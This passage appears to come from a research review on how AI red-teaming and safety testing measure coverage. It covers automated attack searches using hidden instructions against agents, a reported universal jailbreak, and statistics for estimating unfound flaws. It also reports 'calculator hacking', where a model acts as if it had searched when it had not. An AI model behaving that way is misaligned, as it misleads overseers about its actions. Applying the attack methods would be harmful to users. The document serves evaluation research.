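GPT-5-Mini's clean result depends heavily on the threshold. Its average score was just below the highest score it reached, so most of its cells must lie close to 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, at least 70 per cent of its filled cells would have counted as failures. Munshi and colleagues describe these replies as moderate refusals. That description may well be correct, but they also say people should check the judges' scores.

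A weaker judge can miss failures without making the map look much less complete. When Munshi and colleagues replaced their judges with a standard toxicity classifier, the search on Llama-3-8B filled 62 per cent of the cells instead of 63, but found 288 failures instead of 370. The classifier recognised violent or hateful language well but was poor at detecting harmful content in a neutral, technical tone.

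The method also misses whatever the axes leave out. This grid has no axis for subject, and each cell keeps only one prompt, so a failure involving fraud can displace one involving malware. Making the ten categories of harm a third axis would give 6,250 cells, with an average of only 2.4 attempts in each. The search used single text messages, so it couldn't find failures that develop over a conversation.

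Repeated searches of the same model can give different results. In shorter searches of five other models, Munshi and colleagues found an average of 146 failing cells for Mistral Large 3 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 77. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 85, with a standard deviation of about 1. One map may therefore be enough for some models but quite misleading for others. Their comparison with other search methods also contains an error. It lists 173 failing cells for a method that had filled only 45 cells, or 7.2 per cent of the grid.

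### Letting one model examine another

Both methods so far begin with a list or grid that somebody has written. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), an AI model called the "scientist" builds the list as it tests another model, called the "subject". The scientist and subject can also be the same model.

The scientist starts with an archive containing a few trivial tasks. In each round it sees a sample of the archive and proposes two new, related tasks, written as a short program with instructions for the subject and a way to score the answers. It then revises the proposal up to five times, looking for mistakes and adjusting the difficulty to how well the subject does. Whichever model is the scientist, GPT-4o then compares the result with the most similar tasks in the archive and rejects it unless it is "interestingly new". The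 subject tries the surviving tasks several times, and each one is recorded as a capability or a failure. Code can check exact answers, and an AI judge scores the rest.

Lu, Hu and Clune ran 5,000 rounds with each of three pairs of models from 2024:

- GPT-4o examining itself produced 1,330 new tasks, which fell into 25 groups.
- GPT-4o examining Llama3-8B produced 1,395.
- Claude Sonnet 3.5 examining GPT-4o produced 2,873, in 46 groups.

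The first run cost about $450, or 34 cents for each task kept. It showed that GPT-4o could solve a logic puzzle with 17 clues but sometimes failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. A human tester might not have thought to try both.

The first and third runs had the same subject, but Claude found more than twice as many tasks as GPT-4o did. Many of the tasks Claude found were unusual, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. The number of discoveries therefore depends at least as much on the scientist as on the subject, and Lu and colleagues suggest using several scientists. About 20 per cent of proposals still counted as new at the end of the first run. Many of GPT-4o's abilities may have remained undiscovered, or the filter may have accepted minor variations.

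People recruited through an online survey platform checked a sample of tasks from the first run and considered 92.2 per cent of them clear and valid. Their verdicts on GPT-4o's answers largely matched the AI judge's, with an *F1 score* of 0.86. This score combines the share of answers passed by the judge that people also passed with the share of answers passed by people that the judge also passed. If the two shares were equal, people would have rejected about one in seven of the answers that the judge passed.

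The judge was slightly too generous, so the archive probably lists some abilities that GPT-4o didn't have. Its judgements also matched people's less often on very difficult tasks. This is a serious weakness when searching for dangerous abilities, which often involve difficult work that few people can assess. The survey participants may also have misjudged some of the hardest tasks.

The experiments used single text messages, with no tools or long conversations. The method also can't find an ability if the scientist never tests for it. For example, a scientist that refused to write questions about nerve agents would miss any abilities in that area. Lu and colleagues recommend using their method to supplement existing safety tests.

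### What developers and outsiders report on

Prompting a model cannot reveal how much electricity a company used to train it or what the company paid the people who labelled the data, so somebody has to report on these social impacts. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examines who does this, using 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 entirely from developers and 20 from a mix of the two.

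They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They scored each source from 0 to 3 on each subject. A source scored 0 if it didn't mention the subject, 1 if it mentioned it vaguely, 2 if it gave concrete results but little about the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail to understand the evaluation.

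First-party reports averaged 0.77 for the amount of detail they gave, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The scores don't measure the quality of the evaluations. The comparison also favours outsiders, because the researchers found most third-party sources by searching for evaluations of these subjects. A developer's report with nothing on bias scored 0, while a third-party paper with nothing on bias would not have been included as a study of bias. Still, readers who want to know how a model treats different groups will usually learn much more from third-party evaluations.

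Developers and outside evaluators both reported most consistently on sensitive content. Outsiders also covered bias and unequal performance well. Working conditions appeared in only 8 per cent of developers' release reports, and outsiders hardly covered them, since they can't find out who labelled the data unless the developer tells them. Outsiders concentrated on popular models, mainly American and then Chinese.

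The average score for developers' reporting on the environment fell from 2.25 for the four models in the sample from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven from the third quarter of 2025. Reporting on bias also declined, but less steadily. Its average score was 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 in the third.

The researchers interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models to find out why. One said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias got reasonable consideration but wasn't a priority, and that the political climate was a reason to play it down. Another said the environment had become a touchy subject and companies didn't want to look bad. Sensitive content got more attention, partly because it is easier to measure and partly because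 business customers fear for their reputations.

Some of the obstacles are practical. Interviewees said good methods don't exist for most of these subjects, and that some computing providers won't disclose where a data centre is, which makes its environmental impact hard to estimate. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these reasons are, but the reasons fit the pattern in the reports. Reuel and colleagues left out evaluations by organisations such as METR, Apollo and UK AISI, so their results don't show who covers dangerous capabilities.

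### Breadth and success can diverge

A search that succeeds often may be finding the same weakness repeatedly. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, tested this with two automated searchers that attacked AI agents using hidden instructions. The first looked for new kinds of weakness, and the second worked on weaknesses that already seemed promising. Used alone, the first succeeded in 40.0 per cent of its tests and found 81 distinct weaknesses, while the second succeeded in 45.5 per cent but found only 24. The second therefore had the higher success rate but found less than a third as many weaknesses. The two together did best on both measures, with 96 weaknesses and a success rate of 52.4 per cent.

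Damianakis and Psounis found a similar trade-off. They gave two search strategies the same maximum of 529 attempts per scenario. The strategy that kept refining a strong opening attack succeeded in 67.0 per cent of scenarios and used 20 of the 34 techniques. The one that worked through the whole list of techniques succeeded in 42.9 per cent and used 31. A rival attacker trained in advance succeeded in 84.1 per cent, but more than 99 per cent of its successes used the same technique.

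These coverage figures somewhat favour the second strategy, because it took its attacks from the same list that the researchers used to score them. When the comparison used equal numbers of successes, its lead over the best rival was smaller, with 22.9 techniques against 20.4. On a measure of variety that doesn't use the list, one rival matched or beat it over the full set of scenarios. The trade-off between the two strategies is better supported than the exact ranking of attackers.

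A broad search matters because developers train their models on the attacks that testers find. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which training a model on attacks from two narrow groups slightly raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack, from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent.

A broader search doesn't guarantee finding more harm either. In *X-AgentRed*, Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for ordinary requests that lead an agent to do harm when it combines several services, for instance by emailing an internal report to a client. Their simulated environment had 914 tools in 30 services. One existing method used 23.7 per cent of the tools and found harm in 2.7 per cent of its scenarios, while another used 13.9 per cent and found harm in 10.5 per cent. Their own method used the most tools, 41.5 per cent, and found harm most often, in 19.2 per cent of its scenarios.

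The older methods let a model propose the combinations of tools, and the ten most-used tools accounted for 43 to 49 per cent of tool use. The new method follows a map of how one tool's output can feed another, which reduced that share to 24 per cent. But it also made about 23 tool calls per scenario, compared with 8 and 3 for the others, so some of its extra breadth comes from making more calls.

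Two AI judges had to agree before a scenario counted as harmful. Jung and colleagues report that requiring only one judge would have raised their method's rate by 15 to 30 percentage points, depending on the target. That increase is larger than their method's lead over the next best.

### Crowds, experts and automated search

The table compares which parts of a model's range of behaviour each kind of tester reaches. It combines the evidence above with findings from competitions and expert evaluations, but some entries are judgements that nobody has tested directly.

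| Tester | Reaches best | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | Failures that nobody listed, local languages and customs, everyday uses | Tedious or unrewarded cells, and anything that needs private access |
| Experts | Difficult subjects where few people can judge the answer, and long tasks with tools | Most of the grid, because their time is scarce |
| Automated search | Large numbers of listed cells, again and again for each new model | Whatever the list or the examining model leaves out, and failures that the judge doesn't recognise |

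A crowd doesn't always search broadly, because a few dozen people may make most of the attempts, as they did in Gray Swan's 2026 competition. An organiser who assigns every attempt, or pays only for listed failures, loses the unexpected ideas that are a crowd's main advantage. Experts are more useful in some cells than others. For example, a virologist isn't needed to check whether a chatbot is rude in ten languages, because a program can do that overnight.

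A developer could therefore start with an automated search of a published list and have people check a sample of results from every part of the list, including the parts that look safe. Experts could take the cells where people and the AI judge disagree most. The crowd could search freely, with extra prizes for failures that fit no existing cell. The organisers could then add new cells for those failures before the next round.

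Adding cells lowers the coverage percentage until somebody tests them, so a company that advertises its coverage has a reason to stop looking for new cells. A fairer report would include the list of cells and the number added since the last version, along with the percentage.

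## How to estimate what testing has not found

A coverage percentage describes a list somebody wrote, so it can't show what the list leaves out. Statisticians can estimate some of that from how often testers find the same things. Those testers probably have little left to find if nearly every finding repeats an earlier one, and a lot left if most findings are new.

### Flaws seen only once

Suppose that chatbot users run into flaws on 1,000 independent occasions, and that these flaws fall into 60 kinds, 12 of which came up only once. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next observation is of a kind not yet seen. The *Good–Turing estimate* of it is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of observations. Here that is 12 / 1,000, which suggests that about 1.2 per cent of further encounters would involve an unrecorded kind of flaw.

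This works if the encounters are independent, because their order then doesn't matter and any of the 1,000 could equally have come last. An encounter that came last would have been a discovery only if none of the other 999 involved the same kind of flaw, which is true of 12 encounters. The next encounter should therefore have about a 12 in 1,000 chance of being a discovery.

If a kind of flaw has probability *p* of turning up in each encounter, it turns up exactly once in *n* encounters with probability *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by *n* gives the expected value of the estimate, which is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Each term is the probability of one kind multiplied by the chance that *n* − 1 encounters missed it, so the sum is the expected missing mass after *n* − 1 encounters. For *n* encounters, the estimate is therefore too high on average, by at most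 1/*n*, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes.

The 1.2 per cent is a share of encounters with flaws, not of all conversations. If a flaw appears in one conversation in 200, a new kind of flaw would appear in about one in 16,700.

Chance alone would typically move a count of 12 up or down by three or four. The margin of error is much wider if it must hold no matter how common or rare the kinds are. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* quotes a formula for this wider margin. With 1,000 encounters, the margin on the missing mass is plus or minus about 16 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. Narrowing it to one point would take about 257,000 encounters.

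I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on code-breaking at Bletchley Park, published the method in 1953 and gave Turing most of the credit for the idea. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple demonstration of why the method works, but Good later forgot the details.

### From fuzzing to users

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the method to *fuzzing*, in which software runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Böhme treated each path through the program's code as a species and each input as an animal caught in a survey. A crash would also count as a new species.

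After 12 hours on the image library libjpeg-turbo, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, with no crashes. It had seen 447 of those paths only once. Dividing 447 by the number of inputs gives an estimated chance of about one in 142,000 that the next input takes a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, it had seen 95 paths only once, which lowers the estimate to about one in 1.3 million. This figure is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new crash.

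The number of undiscovered paths was harder to estimate. Böhme used the *Chao1* formula, which squares the number of paths seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. After 12 hours this gave 447² / (2 × 70), or about 1,430 undiscovered paths and 6,370 in total. After 24 hours the estimated total was about 5,200, fewer than the 5,392 paths the fuzzer had found by the end of the week.

The fuzzer also adapts, because it builds new inputs from ones that worked. Ten minutes into the run, it had reached 70.5 per cent of the program's statements. Böhme's extrapolation predicted 71.7 per cent after 15 minutes, but the fuzzer reached 83.3 per cent. Human attackers adapt too, so a competition's discoveries might level off just before somebody thinks of a new approach.

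Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, apply the estimate to counts of users' actual encounters with defects. A company deciding whether to release a product wants to know what its users will run into, whereas a fuzzer's results reflect the inputs a machine happens to generate. They call the Good–Turing figure an upper bound on the probability that a user meets a defect testing has missed.

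The estimate is an upper bound only on average. One simulation drew samples of 25 encounters from a program with 20 equally common defects. The estimate averaged 29.3 per cent and the true missing mass averaged 27.7 per cent, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53 per cent of samples. With 100 encounters, this rose to 89 per cent. A company has only one sample, so when it has little data, it cannot rely on the estimate being high enough. It could add a margin for sampling error, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas suggest.

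The 1.2 per cent chance of meeting a new kind of flaw applies to each encounter, so a user who runs into ten flaws has an 11 per cent chance of meeting at least one new kind.

Fixing a defect can expose others. If a program crashes when some users sign in, those users never encounter the defects on the next screen. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that these hidden defects don't affect the estimate for the current version, since nobody can reach them yet. But the estimate needs recalculating once the company fixes the sign-in screen, and the same would apply when an AI developer changes a model's refusal training or filters.

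### Two teams and their overlap

*Capture–recapture* uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many flaws exist. Dan Geer's 2015 column for USENIX, a computing association, explains the method with frogs in a pond. A biologist catches some frogs, marks them and lets them go, then catches a second sample and counts the marked ones. Software engineers have long used this method to estimate how many defects their inspectors missed.

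Suppose an in-house team finds 40 flaws in a model, an outside team finds 30, and 12 flaws are on both lists. The in-house team found 12 of the outside team's 30, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of the flaws the outside team missed, its 40 flaws are 40 per cent of the total, so the total is 100. In general, the estimated total is the two teams' counts multiplied together and divided by the number of flaws both found, here 40 × 30 / 12. Together the teams found 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain unfound.

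A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 97 flaws, with an approximate 95 per cent interval from 65 to 129. The number of undiscovered flaws could therefore be from about 7 to 71. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates, so two teams may well be too few.

A wide interval shows that the estimate is uncertain, but the formula's result doesn't show whether the two searches were independent or whether somebody matched the findings badly. In these invented cases, one team always finds 40 flaws and the other finds 30.

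| What happens | Flaws on both lists | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teams search independently | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Another 100 flaws are beyond both teams' methods | 12 | 100 | 200 |
| Each team mostly searches its own half of the subjects | 3 | 400 | 100 |
| Three shared flaws go down as different flaws | 9 | 133 | 100 |

The second case is the most worrying for safety, because the estimate is too low and the data look exactly like those in the first. This can happen when two teams both test only in English or use the same automated attacker. Milder versions are common because some flaws are easier to find than others. Both teams tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

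*The History Is the Detector* (2026) gives an example from software security. An AI system scanned the same version of Pillow, an image library, ten times with identical settings. Individual runs reported 125 to 147 findings, and the ten together produced 243, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. The estimated total was 302, which would mean the scans had found about four fifths of it. The paper describes this total as what the method can reach, not the number of vulnerabilities in Pillow. That version contained 21 vulnerabilities that people later disclosed and fixed, but the system's first stage passed only five of them to the AI for examination, so no number of repeats could have found the other 16.

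Divided assignments cause the opposite error, as in the third case. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) found that AI agents and a conventional code scanner were good at different things. One configuration of Claude Opus 4.6 found all the SQL injection flaws that the scanner had reported, but none of its cross-site request forgery flaws. Small overlaps like this can make the estimated total much too large. An organiser can reduce the error by estimating each subject separately, provided both teams have searched it.

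Bad matching creates what ecologists call "ghosts". *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that when a genetic test misidentifies an animal, it adds an individual that nobody can recapture, so the estimated population is too high. Similarly, when two teams describe the same flaw in different words, it can be counted as two, which makes the estimated number of flaws too high.

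*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows that such estimates can fail badly without any visible sign. Theodoro used three incomplete logs to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken in simulations where the true number was known. A 95 per cent interval should contain the true number about 95 times in 100. In one environment it did when he matched records by an exact identifier, but it contained the true number only 40 per cent of the time when he matched them by what they described. In a separate test, he made records a fifth more likely to go missing for actions that one of the logs could never capture. The interval barely widened, but it then contained the true number only 19 per cent of the time.

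### The estimates on real testing events

Attack competitions break most of the assumptions behind these estimates. A competition's missing mass is the chance that the next successful attack, by similar attackers working for the same prizes, will be of a new kind. Because attackers aren't ordinary users, it doesn't measure how often users will meet something new. *CART* (2026), which describes an automated attacker that uses each result to choose its next test, likewise warns that its results "do not estimate failure rates in real deployment".

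Attempts aren't independent either. If one person adds 1,000 rewordings of a known attack to the 1,000 encounters in the first example, the estimate falls from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent, though nobody has learned anything about the missing kinds. This matters for events such as Gray Swan's 2026 competition, where about fifty people made most of the attempts. Automated attackers can also lose variety, and *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) cites earlier findings of this as a reason to track the distribution of attacks alongside their success rate.

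Counting people instead of attempts avoids much of this problem. Suppose 400 people enter a competition and 20 kinds of flaw were each found by only one person. Removing a person at random would remove 20 / 400, or 0.05, kinds from the results on average. By the same reasoning as before, an organiser could expect one new kind for every 20 extra entrants. One person can repeat an attack a thousand times without changing the estimate. The method fails if entrants share methods during the event, because it assumes they work independently.

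As with coverage, the result depends heavily on how finely the organiser divides failures into kinds. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) lists published classifications of language models' mistakes with 8 to 20 categories each, one of them based on about 300,000 failures. With categories that broad, probably none would contain exactly one failure, so the estimated missing mass would be zero. If every difference in wording made a new kind, almost all kinds would appear once and the estimate would be close to 100 per cent. Neither estimate is very informative about the model. The organiser should set the sorting rules before looking at the data and report the estimate at two or three levels of detail.

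There may be infinitely many undiscovered kinds of bug. *PROBE* (2026) found that a statistical model with a stable core of common findings and an endless supply of rare ones fit the results of repeated bug searches by AI agents well. If so, testers can't usefully estimate how many bugs remain, but they can still estimate how likely the next finding is to be new.

None of these figures accounts for severity. A flaw that makes a chatbot rude counts as much as one that makes it explain how to build a weapon. An organiser could make a separate estimate for severe flaws, but there may be too few of them for it to be reliable. If testers have found three kinds of severe flaw, once each, the estimated chance that the next severe flaw will be of a new kind is 3 / 3, or 100%. When an estimate of the number of unseen kinds depends heavily on kinds seen only once, *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary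 Materials* (2026) proposes moving it towards the middle of the possible range, which is sensible when the data provide so little information.

### What organisers would have to record

The most common obstacle may be that organisers discard repeat reports. If they keep only the first report of each flaw, the 1,000 encounters in the first example become 60 reports, one for each kind of flaw. The Good–Turing estimate is then 100 per cent, however thorough the testing was. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas reject public bug archives because people usually file a defect only once, no matter how many users it affects. A bounty that pays only the first finder gives everyone else little reason to report the same flaw.

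*Crowdtesting* (2018), which applies capture–recapture to bug reports from crowds of software testers, treats each batch of reports as a new sample and keeps the duplicates, because they are the recaptures. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method for bugs that differ in difficulty and testers who differ in skill. An organiser who wanted to use these methods on an AI model would need to keep:

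- every finding, including repeats, with the time and an anonymous code for the person who made it;
- the number of attempts that found nothing, and what each person was assigned or paid to look for;
- the exact version of the model, its tools and its safeguards;
- the kind and severity of each flaw, as judged by at least two people who don't know which team found it;
- any contact between testers, including methods they shared.

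When two teams are testing, each should finish its list of findings before seeing the other's, and a third party should match the two lists. Most of this is easy to do during an event but nearly impossible to reconstruct afterwards. Nobody has to publish a working attack, because the estimates require only the counts.

### Estimates for language models

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a refined version of Good–Turing to estimate how much language models know but haven't shown. They asked models for lists of mathematical theorems up to 30,000 times, checked the names against reference sources and merged different names for the same theorem. They then estimated how many more theorems would appear if they asked 100 times as much. ChatGPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and the newer ChatGPT-4o named 702, but their estimated totals were 1,064 and 1,189, which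 reverses the ranking.

Across their experiments, Li and colleagues say, models typically express 20 to 50 per cent of what they know. The theorem test doesn't fit that range very well, because seven of the nine models had already named more than half of their estimated total. The estimates also cover only what the same prompt would eventually produce. A model might be able to use a theorem in a proof but never name it in a list, just as it might have a dangerous ability that a standard set of questions never draws out.

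Other researchers forecast how often a known kind of failure will occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability of a bad answer to each test request, because a model may refuse a request 999 times and comply once. They then take the ten highest probabilities and extend the trend to a larger number of requests.

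Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in 10⁴ chance of producing a bad answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10³ chance. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it falls by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in requests, it will be 2.25 for 10,000 requests and about 1.7 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then produce a bad answer about 2 per cent of the time, although a small test would probably have recorded no failures.

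Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude models from 2024, using requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. The forecasts are useful to a developer who would otherwise see only refusals. But they covered at most 1,000 times as many requests as the test, and the researchers assumed that later requests would resemble those in the test, though a determined attacker's requests would not.

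Measuring small probabilities by asking a model the same question thousands of times takes a lot of computing. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, matched the results of this brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Their method requires access to the model's weights, so most outside evaluators couldn't use it on a company's private model. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so results from one version of a question don't reliably predict how the model will answer the others.

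OpenAI has tried to solve the problem that attackers don't represent ordinary users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. The company can use the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the rate after release, then check the forecast later. Good–Turing also needs independent observations, and random samples of ordinary conversations come much closer to that than the results of any competition.

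Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Where the rate later changed by at least half, the simulation usually predicted the direction correctly. But assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall. The largest miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering could reduce.

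They also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in 0.003 per cent or more of GPT-5.4's replies, about one in 33,000, and their review after release found none. Calculator hacking was new with GPT-5.1, and a later test showed that the simulation would have revealed it before that model's release. However, this is a single, fairly common behaviour, so it is limited evidence that the method can find new ones.

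Outsiders can run a weaker version of this test without the company's records. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for recent private data. Both versions are poor at finding very rare failures, which could still be catastrophic. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

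## What a clean result or an unclaimed bounty proves

If a simulation of a million conversations turns up no dangerous failures, that is evidence that the model is safe, but its failures may be too rare to have appeared. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives formulas for calculating how strong the evidence is.

### Weighing a clean sheet

The calculation compares two hypotheses about a model. The model gives a harmful answer to a share pᵤ of the test prompts under *elevated risk*, and to a smaller share, pₛ, under *acceptable risk*. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the test result under elevated risk divided by its probability under acceptable risk. A reader updates on the result by multiplying their earlier odds of elevated risk by this ratio.

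A model that fails on a share p of prompts has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n independent prompts. The likelihood ratio for a clean result, comparing a model with failure rate pᵤ to one with failure rate pₛ, is therefore [(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]ⁿ.

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose that a model with elevated risk has a 1 per cent chance of failing on each prompt, and a model with acceptable risk has half that chance. The probability of no failures is then 0.5 per cent under elevated risk and 7.4 per cent under acceptable risk, so a clean result cuts the odds of elevated risk to about a fourteenth of what they were. Someone who thought elevated risk was 50 per cent likely should now think it about 7 per cent likely. One *bit* of evidence halves or doubles the odds, so this result provides 3.8 bits.

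Now suppose that elevated risk means failing once in 10,000 prompts. The chance of a clean result is 94.9 per cent if the risk is elevated and 97.4 per cent if it is acceptable. A clean result therefore provides 0.04 bits of evidence against elevated risk, and someone who initially put the probability of elevated risk at 50 per cent should still put it at just over 49 per cent.

| Failure rate under elevated risk | No failures in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
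|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.78 bits towards acceptable risk | 2.77 bits towards acceptable risk |
| 1 in 200 | 1.88 bits towards acceptable risk | 0.88 bits towards acceptable risk |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.38 bits towards acceptable risk | 0.63 bits towards elevated risk |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 bits towards acceptable risk | 0.96 bits towards elevated risk |

A single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result if the elevated rate is below about 1 in 750, and weaker evidence if the rate is higher. Above about 1 in 375, even a single failure is reassuring, because a model with elevated risk would probably have failed more often. At a rate of 1 in 100, for example, it would fail about five times in 520 prompts.

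Setting acceptable risk at half the elevated rate is a choice, and a stricter definition would make a clean result stronger evidence. If an acceptable model never failed, the 3.8 bits would become 7.5. But the 0.04 bits would become only 0.08, so 520 prompts provide little evidence about very rare failures under any definition.

### The evidential ceiling

The paper defines the *evidential ceiling* as the largest factor by which one result could move the odds under a fixed testing budget. A clean result is the strongest evidence of safety that a set of prompts can give, so the formula above also gives the ceiling on evidence of safety. Rescoring or regrouping the same answers can't raise it.

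Rearranging the formula shows that a tester needs roughly −ln τ / [pᵤ(1 − r)] clean prompts, where τ is the factor by which the tester wants to multiply the odds and r is pₛ divided by pᵤ. With r at one half, halving the odds takes 138 clean prompts when the elevated rate, pᵤ, is 1 in 100, and 13,862 when it is 1 in 10,000. Cutting the odds to a tenth takes 458 and 46,049 at those rates.

The right τ depends on what is at stake. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one. It should then allow release only when the odds of elevated risk are 1 to 100 or lower. Starting from even odds, that takes 915 clean prompts at a rate of 1 in 100, which is practical, and 92,097 at a rate of 1 in 10,000, which probably isn't.

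The paper takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most anyone could feasibly run. Even that many can't halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Nobody knows whether help with biological weapons, say, is that rare in any given model. If it is, larger sets of prompts won't help, and a company would have to base its safety case on another kind of evidence.

### Eight test suites

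The paper applies these formulas to eight widely used test suites, with between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. A suite needs at least 299 prompts for a model that fails on 1 per cent of prompts to have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing without a failure. Seven of the eight are that large, but none is large enough to meet the same standard for a model that fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts. Such a model would pass AdvBench without a failure 59 per cent of the time, and the largest suite 12 per cent of the time.

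Comparing two models is harder. If an old model fails on 1 per cent of prompts and a new one on 0.5 per cent, the suites have a 15 to 59 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take about 3,700 prompts per model. A company could therefore have good evidence that its new model rarely fails without having good evidence that it is safer than the last one.

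The audit reveals little about the quality of the suites, because it uses assumed failure rates and takes only the number of prompts from each suite. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so neither measures harmful help. But companies and researchers cite all eight suites to support claims about safety, and the arithmetic shows how far the suites' size alone can support those claims.

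Companies could also report a clean result more usefully by giving an upper limit on the failure rate. Zero failures in 520 prompts, for example, gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate on such prompts is below about 1 in 174. This limit is much more informative than "no harmful outputs observed", and calculating it requires no new data.

### When nobody wins the bounty

Skilled attackers don't draw prompts from a fixed list, so the failure rate per prompt no longer describes the test. The paper instead uses q₁, the chance that the attackers succeed against a weak system, and q₀, their chance against a strong one. If they fail, the likelihood ratio of weak to strong is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

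The strength of the evidence from a failed attack depends on the gap between the attackers' success rates against weak and strong systems. Attackers who beat 90 per cent of weak systems and 10 per cent of strong ones provide 3.17 bits of evidence when they fail, as much as about 4,400 AdvBench-style prompts at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If they also beat 85 per cent of strong systems, their failure provides only 0.58 bits, because they fail against 15 per cent of strong systems and 10 per cent of weak ones. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show that a test is informative.

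An unclaimed bounty works the same way, except that somebody has to both find an attack and submit it. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Bounty | q₁ | q₀ | If nobody wins | If somebody wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large, active field | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.17 bits towards a strong system | 2.58 bits towards a weak one |
| The same field, but half the potential winners keep quiet | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.44 bits | 2.58 bits |
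| A small vetted field | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.16 bits | 1.58 bits |

Someone who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that the system was weak should lower that to 31 per cent if the large bounty goes unclaimed, but only to 47 per cent if the small one does. A company that advertised the unclaimed small bounty as proof of strong safeguards would be greatly overstating the evidence.

Twenty excellent testers may have a better chance of claiming a bounty than a thousand beginners, provided they seriously try. The 0.60 and 0.10 in the first row could come from 20 independent testers who each have a 4.5 per cent chance against a weak system and about a 0.5 per cent chance against a strong one. If only four of the 20 do any work, the evidence from an unclaimed bounty falls to a fifth, or about 0.23 bits. Readers can't tell which of these bounties the company ran unless they know how many people tried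 and for how long.

An organiser could estimate q₁ with a positive control, such as an older system with a known universal jailbreak, included among the targets without announcement. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a system known to be strong. If the organiser can set only an upper limit on q₀, using that limit in the formula gives a cautious estimate of the strength of the evidence.

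### Possible and impossible

Whether a model can fail in a certain way at all is a separate question from how often it fails. A single failure proves that it can, while a clean result is much weaker evidence that it can't.

OpenAI reports that expert attackers at the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. This one success proved that GPT-5.5's safeguards could be bypassed in this way, no matter how many earlier attacks had failed.

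Somebody has to reproduce a reported success before it can be relied on, since a judge can mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. If a false finding has a 5 per cent chance of passing the check, passing multiplies the odds that the behaviour is possible by up to 20. Passing a second, independent check of the same quality raises that factor to up to 400.

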